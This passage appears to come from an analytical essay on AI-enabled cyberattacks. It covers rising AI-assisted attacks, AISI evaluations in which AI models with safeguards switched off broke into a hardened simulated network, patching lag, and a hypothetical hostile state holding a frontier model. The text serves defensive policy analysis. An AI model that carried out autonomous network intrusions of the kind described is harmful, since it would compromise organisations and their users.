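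Attacks seem to have increased since the summer. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of the rise may come from victims getting better at recognizing AI, or more willing to report it. But the rise fits the order we would expect from AISI's lag, with capable closed models in the spring and cheap, weaker ones in widespread criminal use a few months later. If most attackers are using models well below the frontier, though, a longer lag at the frontier wouldn't have stopped them.

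Speed also favors the attacker because defenders can be slow to notice a breach. Farhang and Grossklags found that victims of earlier breaches took more than six months on average to notice. ARTEX is noisy enough that it may set off alerts, but the FBI fears that defenders will have too little time to coordinate a response. Even a company that notices within a day, far faster than that average, can be 21 hours late.

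### New capabilities before the old repairs are done

On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a much harder simulated network called Zero Energy. Unlike "The Last Ones", it had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

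The test was still easier than an attack on a well-run company. According to Help Net Security, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, and no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

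OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In that time, the best models went from occasionally succeeding against a small, weakly defended network to consistently succeeding against a hardened one. Haigh expects open models with comparable cyber skills during 2027. If open models remain four to seven months behind the best models, they would reach that level between January and April.

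So the defenders face a series of buffers, each of which begins before they have finished the last round of repairs. If new capabilities appear every five months and a round of repairs takes eight, the defenders fall three months further behind each time unless they can work on several rounds at once. The growing backlog in Anthropic's record seems to fit this pattern, although many of its entries may be harmless.

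Some defenses keep working against newer AI models. Taking a system off the internet, for example, makes it harder for both this year's and next year's models to reach. The NCSC therefore tells organizations to cut unnecessary exposure, replace equipment that they can't patch or monitor, and prepare to isolate and recover any systems that attackers get into.

### If the leader had meant to attack

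Nobody in this episode was trying to win a conflict. Anthropic announced its model the day it began sharing it with defenders, so for its partners, both the followers' lag and the delay before defenders learned of the danger were close to zero. A hostile leader would have kept the model secret.

Suppose a hostile state had controlled Mythos Preview in April. Other countries would have had to wait 16 days for GPT-5.5, even if OpenAI had let all of them use it immediately. If they had then found and fixed the important flaws instantly and installed the patches at the speed Verizon measured, half their systems would have been safe after 71 days. An attacker who could do lasting damage within two months would have needed a lead of at most 16 days, and perhaps none.

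But it is hard to see what lasting damage that model could have done. The April version could take over small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but it failed to complete AISI's other range, a simulation of industrial equipment. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Victims might also have restored their systems before the attacker could win. This case is therefore weak evidence that a short lead is safe, because the capability was so far from being a decisive technology.

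Software is also one of the easiest things to defend quickly. Mozilla could put 271 repairs into one version of Firefox and send it to users over the internet, but a navy can't make its submarines' hulls quieter by sending an update. If defenders with the leader's own AI still built up a backlog when they only had to change code, most physical defenses would probably take longer. On the other hand, an admiral can order work on a navy's few dozen submarines, while the world's software has thousands of maintainers, many of them unpaid volunteers who can ignore Anthropic's reports.
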